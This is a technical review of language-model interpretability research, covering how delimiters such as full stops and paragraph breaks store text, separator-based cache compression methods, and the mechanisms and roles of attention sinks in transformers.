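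Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning by asking GPT-4o to delete only the stopwords and punctuation that did not affect it. Accuracy still fell, by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and by 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. On BABILong, Mistral and Qwen did slightly worse after these selective deletions than when every stopword and punctuation mark was deleted, which is strange because deleting fewer tokens should not destroy more stored information. GPT-4o had to reproduce each long text, and it may have changed or dropped some facts. Differences this small could also be noise.

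The reconstruction scores don't match the effects of deletion well either. Determiners had some of the best scores, but deleting articles, the most common determiners, made no difference to Llama-3-8B's performance on BABILong. The ablations of commas in film reviews are better evidence that models use the information stored at punctuation, because they change the model's vectors without changing the text.

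### Whole sentences from a single full stop

McCoy and colleagues trained more specialized decoders, which used only vectors from full stops. They took these vectors from five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. Each decoder was a new six-layer transformer trained to reconstruct the sentence or list before the full stop from a single vector. A reconstruction counted as correct only if it matched the original word for word.

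| Text before the full stop | Example | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object | "The spy helped the poet" | 100% in every model and every layer tested |
| Lists of three to five nouns | "lion, trouble, kindness" | usually above 85% |
| Sentences with varied grammar, such as subordinate clauses | "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" | usually above 50% |

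These results are impressive, because one wrong word in a long sentence makes the whole reconstruction wrong. A decoder also needs to recover word order, because "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain" contain the same words.

However, the amount of information is smaller than it seems. The simple sentences used 80 nouns and 16 verbs, which allow 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 combinations, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. Specifying a list of five different nouns from a vocabulary of 300 takes about 41 bits. The vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 dimensions, so either amount should fit easily.

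Each decoder also learned its small vocabulary and sentence patterns in training, and was tested on new combinations but never on new words. Ordinary sentences draw on tens of thousands of words, and these results don't show how many of them a full stop would preserve. The test texts also had only one sentence or list before the full stop, so the results don't show what remains of earlier sentences.

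Attention heads in the first layer can read only token embeddings, so the full stop cannot yet hold the results of earlier processing at the words. To score perfectly at that layer, the decoder must be recovering something close to a copy of the words and their order. Softmax also gives every visible token a positive weight, so each word can leave at least a faint trace in the vectors at later positions. A powerful decoder may be able to use these traces even if the model never does.

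If so, other positions should hold much of the sentence too. McCoy and colleagues did not train these decoders on other positions, such as the last noun, which would have been a useful control. In their causal test on GPT-OSS-20b, however, the approximated vectors worked best when they were built as if each token held information about itself and all earlier tokens. So full stops are not the only tokens that store earlier text, at least in that model.

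Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a simpler method, training linear probes on full-stop vectors from the last layers of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20b. The probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. A linear probe does very little computation, so the words must be present in the vectors in a form that is easy to read. The vocabulary was again small, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and every sentence followed the same pattern.

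### How the vector keeps words in order

A vector that was only the sum of a sentence's word vectors would lose the word order. If "dogs" has the vector (2, 1), "chase" has (0, 3) and "cats" has (1, −1), then "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" both sum to (3, 3).

McCoy and colleagues propose that models avoid this problem by combining each word with a role, such as its place in the sentence. The format is called a tensor product representation. They use the word "fillers" for the elements that occupy the roles, which is another meaning unrelated to inserted dots. In the simplest version, each role has its own column in a small table of numbers:

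| | First word: "dogs" | Second word: "chase" | Third word: "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First number** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second number** | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Swapping the two animals now produces a different table. In mathematical terms, each role has a vector too. The role vectors here are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector puts the word in the correct column, and adding the results gives the whole table. The general formula is

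$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a word, $r_i$ is the vector for its role and ⊗ is this multiplication. The matrix $W$ and the fixed vector $b$ turn the table into a single vector of the right length. They can also rotate and stretch it, so the columns need not be visible in a model's actual numbers.

To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the full-stop vectors. They gave its output to the decoders they had trained on the real vectors and checked whether the decoders produced the correct sentences. They could compare kinds of role by changing what $r_i$ stood for.

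For complex sentences, the best role was a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence. Its grammatical role, such as the subject of a subordinate clause, worked much less well, even with new decoders trained to write a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. Full stops therefore seem to preserve word order better than grammatical structure. The structure may be stored elsewhere, since roles based on grammar gave the best approximation of GPT-OSS's vectors across the whole input when it performed tasks such as changing sentences into the passive.

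In a middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder rebuilt 71% of complex sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's imitations. McCoy and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the real vectors follow the format with some noise, while the formula follows it exactly. The higher figure doesn't mean that the full stop holds enough information to rebuild 96% of sentences, because the formula receives the words of the sentence as input and can restore details that the real vector has lost. Zhang and McCoy found that formulas of this kind explained somewhat over 60% of the variation in language models' full-stop vectors, so those vectors may also hold other content.

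The format also allows precise edits. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the part of a full-stop vector that represented one noun and added the part for another, and the decoder usually wrote the sentence with the new noun. But they acknowledge that these results come from a newly trained decoder, not from the language model.

Their tests on GPT-OSS suggest that a language model may often not need the copy of a word at the full stop. Changing a word's identity by editing only the vectors at the word itself worked almost as well as editing its traces at all the relevant positions. They conclude that GPT-OSS keeps the identities of words fairly close to the words themselves. This conclusion assumes that later positions did not pick up the change from the edited word. Editing a single position worked much less well when they moved a word to a different role, so information about structure seems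 to be more widely spread.

### What a paragraph break holds

A delimiter can also carry information about the text that comes next. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) studied the blank line between paragraphs, which many models treat as one token. They saved the vectors at this token from every layer while a model was writing, inserted them into a prompt containing only a start token and a blank line, and let the model continue. The new prompt contained no topic, so whatever the model wrote about had to come from the transplanted vectors.

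Each continuation was scored by how similar in meaning it was to the paragraph the model had originally written, with higher scores meaning closer. For Llama-3.2-3B, continuations from the transplanted vectors scored 0.43, compared with 0.20 for an empty prompt and 0.50 for a prompt with the first five tokens of the real paragraph. When the model saw all the earlier text and wrote the paragraph again, the score was 0.82. The break therefore held a rough idea of the next paragraph, but not its details.

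Pochinkov and colleagues then used Gemma-2-9B to test when this information appears. They took 20 pairs of paragraphs on different topics and repeated the transplant with tokens up to ten places before and after the break. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one example, a paragraph on blockchain came before one on Mayan architecture. Similarity to the blockchain paragraph was 0.45 to 0.55 before the break and 0.20 to 0.30 at the break.

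The rise at the break is striking, but the method is biased towards finding one. A transplant shows what the model would write next, which in the middle of a paragraph is normally the rest of the same sentence. The vectors there could already hold information about the next paragraph that doesn't affect those words. Likewise, the similarity to blockchain could fall at the break even if the vectors still held a lot of information about the old paragraph, because the model would be unlikely to repeat it. The high figure after the break is less surprising, since those tokens are already words of the new paragraph.

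Some of the effect at the break also comes from the choice of the next word. In a related test, Pochinkov and colleagues mixed the layers of two runs that led to different second topics. The largest effects came from layers 25 to 35 of 42, but the output layer added a jump of about 0.1, which they attribute to its direct influence on the first word. The effects in the middle layers show that more than one word is involved. However, the prompt in that test named both topics, so a head at the break could have retrieved the second one from the prompt.

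They also tested whether the blank-line token itself triggers the change by substituting it for other tokens near the real break. When they placed it five tokens too early, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. They found the effect in some cases but not generally. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the similarity at the real break, where the substitution changes nothing, was 0.62 in this test and 0.48 in the earlier one.

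### Discarding everything except separators

How much a delimiter holds matters in practice because the KV cache grows with every token, and long texts can fill a computer's memory. If the entries for delimiters already contain the information needed for later text, a system could discard most of the others. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle. For each new token, it keeps the cached keys and values of the first few tokens, the most recent tokens and all the separators. The separators are punctuation marks such as commas and full stops, together with spaces, tabs and newlines.

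The first test of the method used Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The table lists each accuracy next to the average share of the full cache that the method used.

| Entries kept | GSM8K accuracy | Cache used | MMLU accuracy | Cache used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.3% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| First 3 and latest 256 tokens | 68.6% | 26% | 62.1% | 38% |
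| First 3 and latest 380 tokens | 71.4% | 48% | 63.4% | 53% |
| First 3, latest 256 and all separators | 77.2% | 47% | 64.7% | 45% |

Adding the separators recovered almost all the lost accuracy on GSM8K and 2.6 of the 3.6 points lost on MMLU. Using the extra memory for additional recent tokens instead helped much less. The model had ordinary training, so its separators had become useful without special training.

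The model may have needed fairly simple information from the distant text. On GSM8K, the prompt starts with eight solved problems and ends with the new one. Chen and colleagues print one example that is about 75 words long, including its solution. The new problem and the model's working would often fit within the latest 256 tokens, and the separators would then have to preserve only the solved examples. Those examples help the model, but it doesn't need their exact names and numbers to solve a different problem.

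To test whether any regularly spaced tokens would also help, Chen and colleagues kept one token in every 8 or 16 instead of the separators, and they report clearly worse results on both benchmarks. The comparison on GSM8K may be unfair, because the cache sizes imply that separators made up nearly 30% of the distant tokens, while keeping one in eight preserves only 12.5%. On MMLU, separators were only about 11% of the distant tokens, so one in eight is a better match.

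Choosing tokens without regard to their type may work nearly as well as keeping separators. H2O, SnapKV and PyramidKV keep tokens according to how much attention they receive. With about the same amount of memory, they scored 75.8% to 76.5% on GSM8K under lenient answer extraction, compared with 77.2% for SepLLM and 77.8% for the full cache. They may still keep many separators, though, since Chen and colleagues designed SepLLM after noticing that separators receive a lot of attention.

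Hiding a sentence in a long text and asking for it later is a better test of detailed storage than the solved mathematics problems, because the hidden sentence contains the specific information that the answer requires. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM found the sentence in most cases, although it had discarded all of the sentence's tokens except any separators. The method that kept only the first and latest tokens failed.

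They also explain why an ordinary model might store information at separators. They argue that because separators are very frequent in text, other tokens must give them high attention, or else the model would not write them so often. But the attention that a comma receives is not the same as the probability that the model writes another comma. A model can predict a comma from the grammar of a sentence without attending to any earlier comma.

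*Model Tells You What to Discard* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FastGen, which is more selective. According to Chen and colleagues, it adapts what it keeps to each attention head. One policy it can apply to a head is to keep punctuation. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that some heads respond mainly to commas and others mainly to phrases. SepLLM ignores such differences because it discards the same tokens for every head.

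### Training models to store text at delimiters

Chen and colleagues also applied the same restriction during training. If a model can reach distant text only through separators and recent tokens, training rewards it for putting useful information there. They trained versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the results were:

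| Tokens visible during training | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 33.3% |
| First few and latest 64 | 26.7% |
| First few, latest 64 and all separators | 29.0% |
| First few, latest 128 and all separators | 33.2% |

With 64 recent tokens, separators recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, even though the model had trained under this restriction from the start. Doubling the recent tokens to 128 recovered nearly all the rest. Predicting the last word of a passage may depend on exact earlier words, which a compressed record can easily lose. On SciQ, a science question set, separators recovered about three quarters of the loss, so their value depends heavily on the task.

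Fine-tuning an existing model was much quicker. After 200 steps of training on long texts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.6% on GSM8K with the reduced cache, slightly above the original's 77.3%. The base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, needed 500 steps and went from 54.4% to 56.0%. The extra training could account for these small gains, because the full-cache scores come from models without it, so the results don't show that discarding text improves reasoning.

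In these experiments, the designers chose separators to store the text. In *Nugget* (2023), Qin and Van Durme instead trained a scorer to choose the storage positions, and their system compresses a text by keeping only the vectors at those positions. The scorer mostly selects delimiters, although it could have selected other tokens. The training task required compression, but no rule favored delimiters, so they seem to be convenient places to store text when a model has to compress it. An ordinary language model can still attend to every earlier word, so it has less need to rely on them.

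## What attention sinks are and how they form

SepLLM always keeps the first few tokens of a text. A start token can't hold information about the words after it, but the first token is worth keeping because it is usually an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention from most later positions, whatever its content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to Xiao and colleagues, who found that models with a sliding window of visible tokens need sink tokens to keep working well. Earlier researchers had noticed the same pattern and called it "null attention" or a "no-op".

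A position counts as a sink because of the attention it receives, and as a delimiter summary because of what it contains. One position could be both, since sinks sometimes form at full stops and newlines. But heavy attention to a position doesn't show that much information is moving from it, because a head multiplies each attention weight by the position's value vector. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a position whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to one whose value vector has length 1, the first contributes 0.08 to the output and the second contributes 0.2. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token in Llama-3-8B has much shorter value vectors than other tokens do.

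### Measuring a sink

For each head, Gu and colleagues average the attention that position *k* receives from itself and every later position in a text of *T* tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}$$

A head has a sink at position *k* if its average attention to *k* exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. A model's sink rate is the percentage of its heads, across all layers, that meet this condition. The average tends to fall as texts get longer, so fair comparisons need a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first of 64 positions an average of about 0.07, and the 0.3 threshold is roughly four times that.

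By this measure, the first token is a sink in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama-2-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. The rates stay high for strings of random tokens (70%, 90% and 91%), so sinks can form without meaningful text.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and the choice greatly affects the sink rate. With a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found a sink rate of only 46% in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that scored 99%. The rate was 78% in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. This is a percentage of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as almost 80% of the attention going to the start token. If 78% of heads each give the start token 0.8 of their attention, the average over all heads could be as low as 0.63.

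Other criteria can be even more sensitive. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines one that researchers use for models that process images. In a 3-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 cut the share of tokens counted as sinks from 10–15% to about 0.1% or less. In the 7-billion-parameter version, 6–8% of tokens still counted as sinks at a threshold of 30.

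The threshold of 0.3 is still used, and *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapts it to Mamba, an architecture without ordinary attention. But researchers can't assume that the sink is at the first position in every kind of model. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.

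### The circuit in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) give the most detailed account of how a sink forms. They studied the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which has two features that many newer models lack. It adds a learned vector $p_i$, the positional encoding, to the embedding of whatever token is at position *i*. Each head also adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query and another, $b_K$, to every key.

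Before scaling, the score that position *i* gives position *j* is therefore

$$(x_i W_q + b_Q)(x_j W_k + b_K)^\top$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the two positions, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that turn them into queries and keys. Multiplying this out gives four terms. The two that contain $b_K$ are the same for every *j*, and softmax ignores anything that raises all scores equally. One of the remaining terms measures how well the contents of the two positions match. The other is

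$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_k^\top x_j^\top$$

This term depends on *j* but not on *i*, so it raises or lowers the score of position *j* by the same amount for every position that attends to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the term is far larger at the first position than elsewhere. A modest difference in scores is enough to create a sink. If the first position has a scaled score of 5 and 39 other positions have scores of 0, the first gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 39), or 79% of the attention.

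The large shift starts with the first positional encoding, $p_1$. The MLP in the first layer turns $p_1$ into a vector with massive activations at three coordinates, meaning values more than 15 standard deviations from the average. In later layers, the vector $b_Q W_k^\top$ is also unusually large at these coordinates, so multiplying the two vectors gives a high score. Most of this effect is the same for every text because $p_1$ is the same.

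Ran-Milo and colleagues call the sum of $p_i$ and the MLP's output for it the effective positional encoding. At the first position, it closely approximates what the MLP adds because of that position's encoding, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction). It matches the whole first layer, including attention and normalization, less closely, with a similarity of 0.76.

To test the circuit, they changed one part at a time while GPT-2 processed 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention from the last 20 tokens to position 1 in layers 4 to 11 of 12.

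| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first positional encoding with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 in the first MLP's output | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw encodings there instead | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's embedding but keep its positional encoding | 0.561 |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 |
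| Remove all positional encodings | 0.099 |
| Zero the key projection at the three massive coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero it at three random coordinates | 0.563 |

If attention were spread evenly, position 1 would receive an average of 0.034 here. Replacing the first encoding therefore removes the sink completely, while erasing the token's identity has almost no effect. The two swaps are the best evidence that the MLP matters, because the other test, skipping every MLP, disrupts the whole model. Later layers evidently respond to the processed encoding, not the raw one.

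The evidence for the query bias is weaker, because position 1 still gets more than seven times an even share of attention without it. Some components are necessary only for a full-strength sink, although Ran-Milo and colleagues call each one necessary. They acknowledge that other contributors, which they did not identify, must account for the rest.

### A different route in Llama-2

The GPT-2 circuit can't exist in the same form in Llama-2, which has no learned query bias and represents order by rotating queries and keys instead of adding positional vectors to its embeddings. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that the first token of Llama-2-7B receives little attention in the earliest layers and then a great deal from around layer 2. The norm (length) of the token's vector jumps at the same layer.

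They trace the jump to the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that position's own value, while later positions average several values. An average varies less than the individual values, and with ten independent values and equal weights, its variance is a tenth of theirs. After attention in layer 1, the vector at the first position is therefore unusually far from the typical vector.

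The layer's MLP amplifies this difference. A few of its neurons, which Li and colleagues call super neurons, have exceptionally large weights. One of them responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones, and it writes its output to only a few coordinates. After the model rescales the vector to a standard length, the largest coordinate is about 260 times the average size of the others. The first token's key then points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is, and many heads produce queries that match it.

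Li and colleagues supported this account by creating sinks elsewhere. When they prevented the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. They also created a sink there by scaling up the difference between that position's attention output and the average vector. Scaling up the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so a longer vector is not enough. Both interventions also worked in Llama-3-8B.

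They call the cause "variance", which is slightly misleading. They measured it across many inputs with random first tokens, because a fixed start token would have a variance of zero. But Llama-2 normally begins with a fixed start token, and the sink still forms. The neuron must therefore be responding to how far a particular vector is from the average, which is what the second intervention changed.

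Gu and colleagues ran an experiment whose results fit both circuits. They gave models one token repeated 64 times. Averaging identical values changes nothing, so in Llama every position looks like the first, all of them develop massive activations, and attention spreads across them. The sink rate at the first token fell to 0% in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In GPT2-XL it was still 62%, as we would expect if the sink depends on a positional encoding that only the first token has.

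### Why one circuit can't explain every model

A sink can form before the jump in the norm. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) counts a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Qwen3, sinks formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. The abrupt jump in extreme activations came at layer 6 for both groups, so in the first group the sink formed before the jump. The criterion for a jump was strict, though, and a smaller rise could have come earlier.

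A possible broader warning sign is a change in how the differences between tokens' vectors are distributed over the available directions. This change is clearest two to three layers before a sink forms. Altering the distribution, without touching the attention that the layer had already computed, weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The effects on sink strength were small, differing from those of random changes of equal size by 0.01 to 0.06. The opposite effects suggest that even this broader pattern doesn't have the same role in every model.

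Each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from at least one model that still has sinks. Many models with sinks have no query bias. Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 20% in a small model with no positional encoding, compared with 18% in the same design with Llama's rotary encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite other work that found sinks in transformers without MLPs.

A causal mask makes it easy for a sink to form at the first position, but changing the training data can move it. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second position. It formed at the second or third position when they put the same fixed token there in every text.

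### Secondary sinks

The sinks described so far form early and last through most of the network. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe secondary sinks, which appear in the middle layers, last for 2 to 22 layers and draw less attention. They call the usual kind primary sinks.

Their main example is a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solving competition mathematics problems. Its start token and the two tokens after it are primary sinks. Some much later tokens, such as those at positions 1,120 and 2,768, behave normally up to layer 22. The MLP in that layer then makes their vectors much longer and points them in almost the same direction as the start token's vector. The longer the MLP's output vector, the more attention the token receives and the more layers the sink lasts.

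The tokens that become secondary sinks seem to be selected in earlier layers. They usually carry little meaning, and by layer 19 their vectors already form a separate cluster from those of other uninformative tokens. Attention to the start token is lowest in the middle layers, at about the depth where secondary sinks appear. Wong and colleagues suggest that the new sinks compensate for this drop, but the similar depth alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

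Their search method also limits which sinks they could find. They first located sinks by attention weights, then switched to a faster method that looks for vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start token's vector. The faster method would miss a middle-layer sink whose vector points in a different direction.

Wong and colleagues list secondary sinks in six of 11 model families, all from Alibaba's Qwen series, including its QwQ reasoning models. The list leaves out the DeepSeek model, which is probably one that DeepSeek built on Qwen. Llama-3.1, Phi-4 and CodeLlama did not have secondary sinks. The sinks became more prominent after extra training on mathematics. Wong and colleagues think the sinks may support reasoning, but they did not test whether removing them makes reasoning worse.

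### A place for unused attention

The simplest explanation for sinks is that attention weights must sum to one. A head that detects something rare usually has nothing useful to attend to, so it can put its weight on a position with a very short value vector and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

Barbero and colleagues found a head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the start token. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and hardly any otherwise.

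Gu and colleagues tested the idea by training small models with an extra key in every head. The key's value vector was always zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any head, and the models predicted text as well as before. When the researchers gave the extra key a fixed value vector of large magnitude instead, it was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token became a sink again in 26%. The heads evidently needed a position that could receive attention without affecting the output. Small models whose attention weights did not have to sum to one had almost no sinks.

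In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a model must form attention sinks to solve some tasks. In the task he uses, each input has a start token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens. Only the trigger and ordinary tokens contain random numbers. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, except the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

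The first theorem covers a single attention layer with one head. For any tolerance ε > 0, if the model's worst-case error over all inputs and positions is small enough, the model almost always gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the start token at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a non-trigger position gives a noticeable share of its attention to an ordinary token. The output there must still be almost zero, so the value matrix must shrink that token to almost nothing. If two inputs differ only in one number in such a token, and the trigger comes right after it, the correct averages differ. But the model has erased the difference, so it must get at least one average wrong.

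For several layers, the theorem is much weaker and guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Consistent with this, in a model Ran-Milo trained with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the start token almost no attention while others had strong sinks. He also proves that a single layer whose attention weights don't have to sum to one can solve the task perfectly with no sink.

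How far this result extends to language models depends on its assumptions. The theorems cover models without MLPs, but in a real transformer an MLP might cancel a head's unwanted output. They also require outputs to be almost exactly zero, while a language model may work despite some noise. The start token is the only one whose content isn't random, so the proof shows that the model needs some constant token, but not that this token must come first. The result still fits heads like the one in Gemma well.

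### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose another purpose for sinks, which is to limit how much each attention layer mixes information between positions. Too much mixing could make the vectors at different positions nearly alike, so that the model loses the differences between tokens. Attention that goes to a sink with a short value vector mixes very little.

They express this as a limit on how much a small change to token *i* at the input can affect position *j* after *L* layers:

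$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $C$ is a constant for the model, and a path is a sequence of positions through which the change can travel. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention along one step of the path, summed over heads, with a small addition when the change stays at the same position. If a sink takes 80% of the attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, every step between other positions falls to a fifth of its former weight, and a path with two such steps falls to a twenty-fifth. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it ignores that changing a token can also alter the attention weights themselves.

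To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other vectors. The effect spread much further when they left out the start token. However, this may have happened because Gemma works badly without the token. In their own small models, trained with a start token always in first place, omitting it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

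The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models. The Llama 3.1 family is consistent with this, with sink rates of 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues saw a clear increase with size in only one of five families, but they used the lower threshold, and several of their models already scored above 90%, which left little room for an increase.

The effect of text length is better evidence, because Barbero and colleagues controlled the training. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different maximum text lengths. Models trained on texts of at most 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, and all reached a similar loss. Over-mixing easily explains this, because a longer text gives each position more tokens to average. The need for somewhere to put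 unused attention doesn't easily explain it, since a head must sometimes do nothing in a short text too.

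## Whether attention sinks store information

If heads attend to a sink only because no other token is useful, the sink just absorbs spare attention and need not store anything about the text. This is called the no-op account, after the computing term for an instruction that does nothing. Other researchers think some sinks, especially those at punctuation, do more than absorb attention.

The causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later tokens, so a fixed start token has the same vectors whatever text follows. If a text opens with an ordinary word instead, the first position can hold that word's identity but nothing about the rest of the text.

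Even the first token's identity largely disappears. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the first position. Over 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there, including 31,887 of the 32,000 in Llama-2-7B. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

A constant sink can still affect different texts differently, because later positions give it different amounts of attention. A head that gives the sink 0.9 of its attention passes on much less from the text than one that gives it 0.1. That difference comes from the later position's query, not from information stored at the sink.

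### Early evidence from BERT

BERT reads text in both directions, so the mask argument doesn't apply to it. Its separator token, which marks the end of a passage, can attend to every word and could store a summary of them. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. The paper also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would alter the model's output. From about layer 5 onwards, changes in attention to the separator had very little effect, so the paper proposed that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply.

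This is good evidence that attention to the separator has little effect, but it's indirect evidence about what the separator's vector contains, because the calculation covers small changes to attention weights and never alters the vector itself.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured what each token contributes to a head's output. They multiplied the attention weight by the transformed value vector and took the length of the result:

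$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at *j* after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The separator received large attention weights, but its $f(x_j)$ was short, so it contributed little. Commas and full stops showed a similar pattern. But a short vector can still point in a different direction for each text. Its length limits how strongly the position can affect others, but doesn't show that the position holds no information specific to the text.

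Attention weights alone are even weaker evidence of what a token stores. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) found that a 600-million-parameter translation model from Meta gave about 78% to 87% of its attention over the source sentence to the end-of-sequence token while writing a translation. They call this token a default no-op target. However, the encoder normally lets each token draw on the whole source sentence, so the end-of-sequence token could contain a summary of it. They removed the token from their attention statistics but did not test what the model loses without its contents.

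### Replacing a sink with something constant

Replacing a sink's contents is a better test of whether it stores information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) tested Llama-2-13B with attention limited to 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was over 5,000 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with newlines raised it only to 5.60.

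The model therefore needs something at the start, but the original words hardly matter. The causal mask prevents the first four positions from storing anything about later text. The experiment rules out only that the opening words themselves were important.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the values a model relies on carry information about the text. Setting the few massive values to zero ruined the model's predictions, but fixing them at their average over many texts hardly changed performance. The model therefore uses these values, but they don't hold information specific to the text. They act much like a bias, a constant that a network adds whatever its input.

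This result covers only a few of the thousands of coordinates in the vector at a sink. The others could still vary between texts, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole vector is constant.

More recent evidence also supports the no-op account for some heads. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama-2-7B that Guo and colleagues described in 2024. The head has varied attention patterns on code but attends almost entirely to the first position on Wikipedia text. Its function may apply to code but not to Wikipedia text.

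### How normalization makes sinks look alike

Sun and colleagues explain why the other coordinates matter less than their number suggests. In most current models, each attention layer first rescales the vector at every position to a standard length:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $h$ is the vector and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose that $d$ is 4,096 and that every coordinate is 1 or −1. The vector's length is 64, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. If one coordinate is 1,000 instead, the length is about 1,002, and rescaling shrinks all the others to about a sixteenth of their former size.

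Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates at every sink and in nearly fixed proportions, so different sinks have nearly the same vector after rescaling. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors at the sink tokens differed before the massive activations appeared, but had cosine similarities approaching 1 afterwards. Heads compute keys and values from the rescaled vectors, so the keys and values are also nearly the same across sinks.

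A nearly constant sink vector can still carry some content. In the example, a head that gave the sink 80% of its attention would receive the sink's smaller coordinates at 0.8 ÷ 16, or 0.05, of their normal strength, the same as from an ordinary token with 5% of its attention. The value matrix could also amplify some of these coordinates. Normalization makes a sink a poor place to store a detailed summary, but a high cosine similarity doesn't rule out a faint one.

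### A signal without stored content

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) suggest in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that the no-op account is correct for the first token but incomplete for sinks that form later in a text. They propose that a later sink labels the positions that attend to it, in a process they call "catch, tag, release". Several positions attend strongly to the same sink (catch), and each receives the same addition to its vector (tag). The tag stays in their residual streams (release), where later layers can use it to find the tagged positions.

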